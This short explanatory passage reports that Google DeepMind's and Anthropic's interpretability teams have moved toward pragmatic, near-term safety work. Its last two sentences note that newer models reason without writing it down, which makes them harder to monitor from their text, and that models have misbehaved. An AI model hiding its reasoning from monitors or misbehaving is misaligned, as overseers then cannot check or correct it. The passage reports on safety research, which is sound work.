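Two leading teams have moved away from trying to reverse engineer whole networks. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it would work directly on problems that matter for developing advanced AI safely and measure its progress with experiments. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, no longer sees a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking, according to the interviewer Robert Wiblin. Anthropic's team followed in December 2026. It now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor from their text alone. The team also increasingly has to investigate why models have misbehaved.
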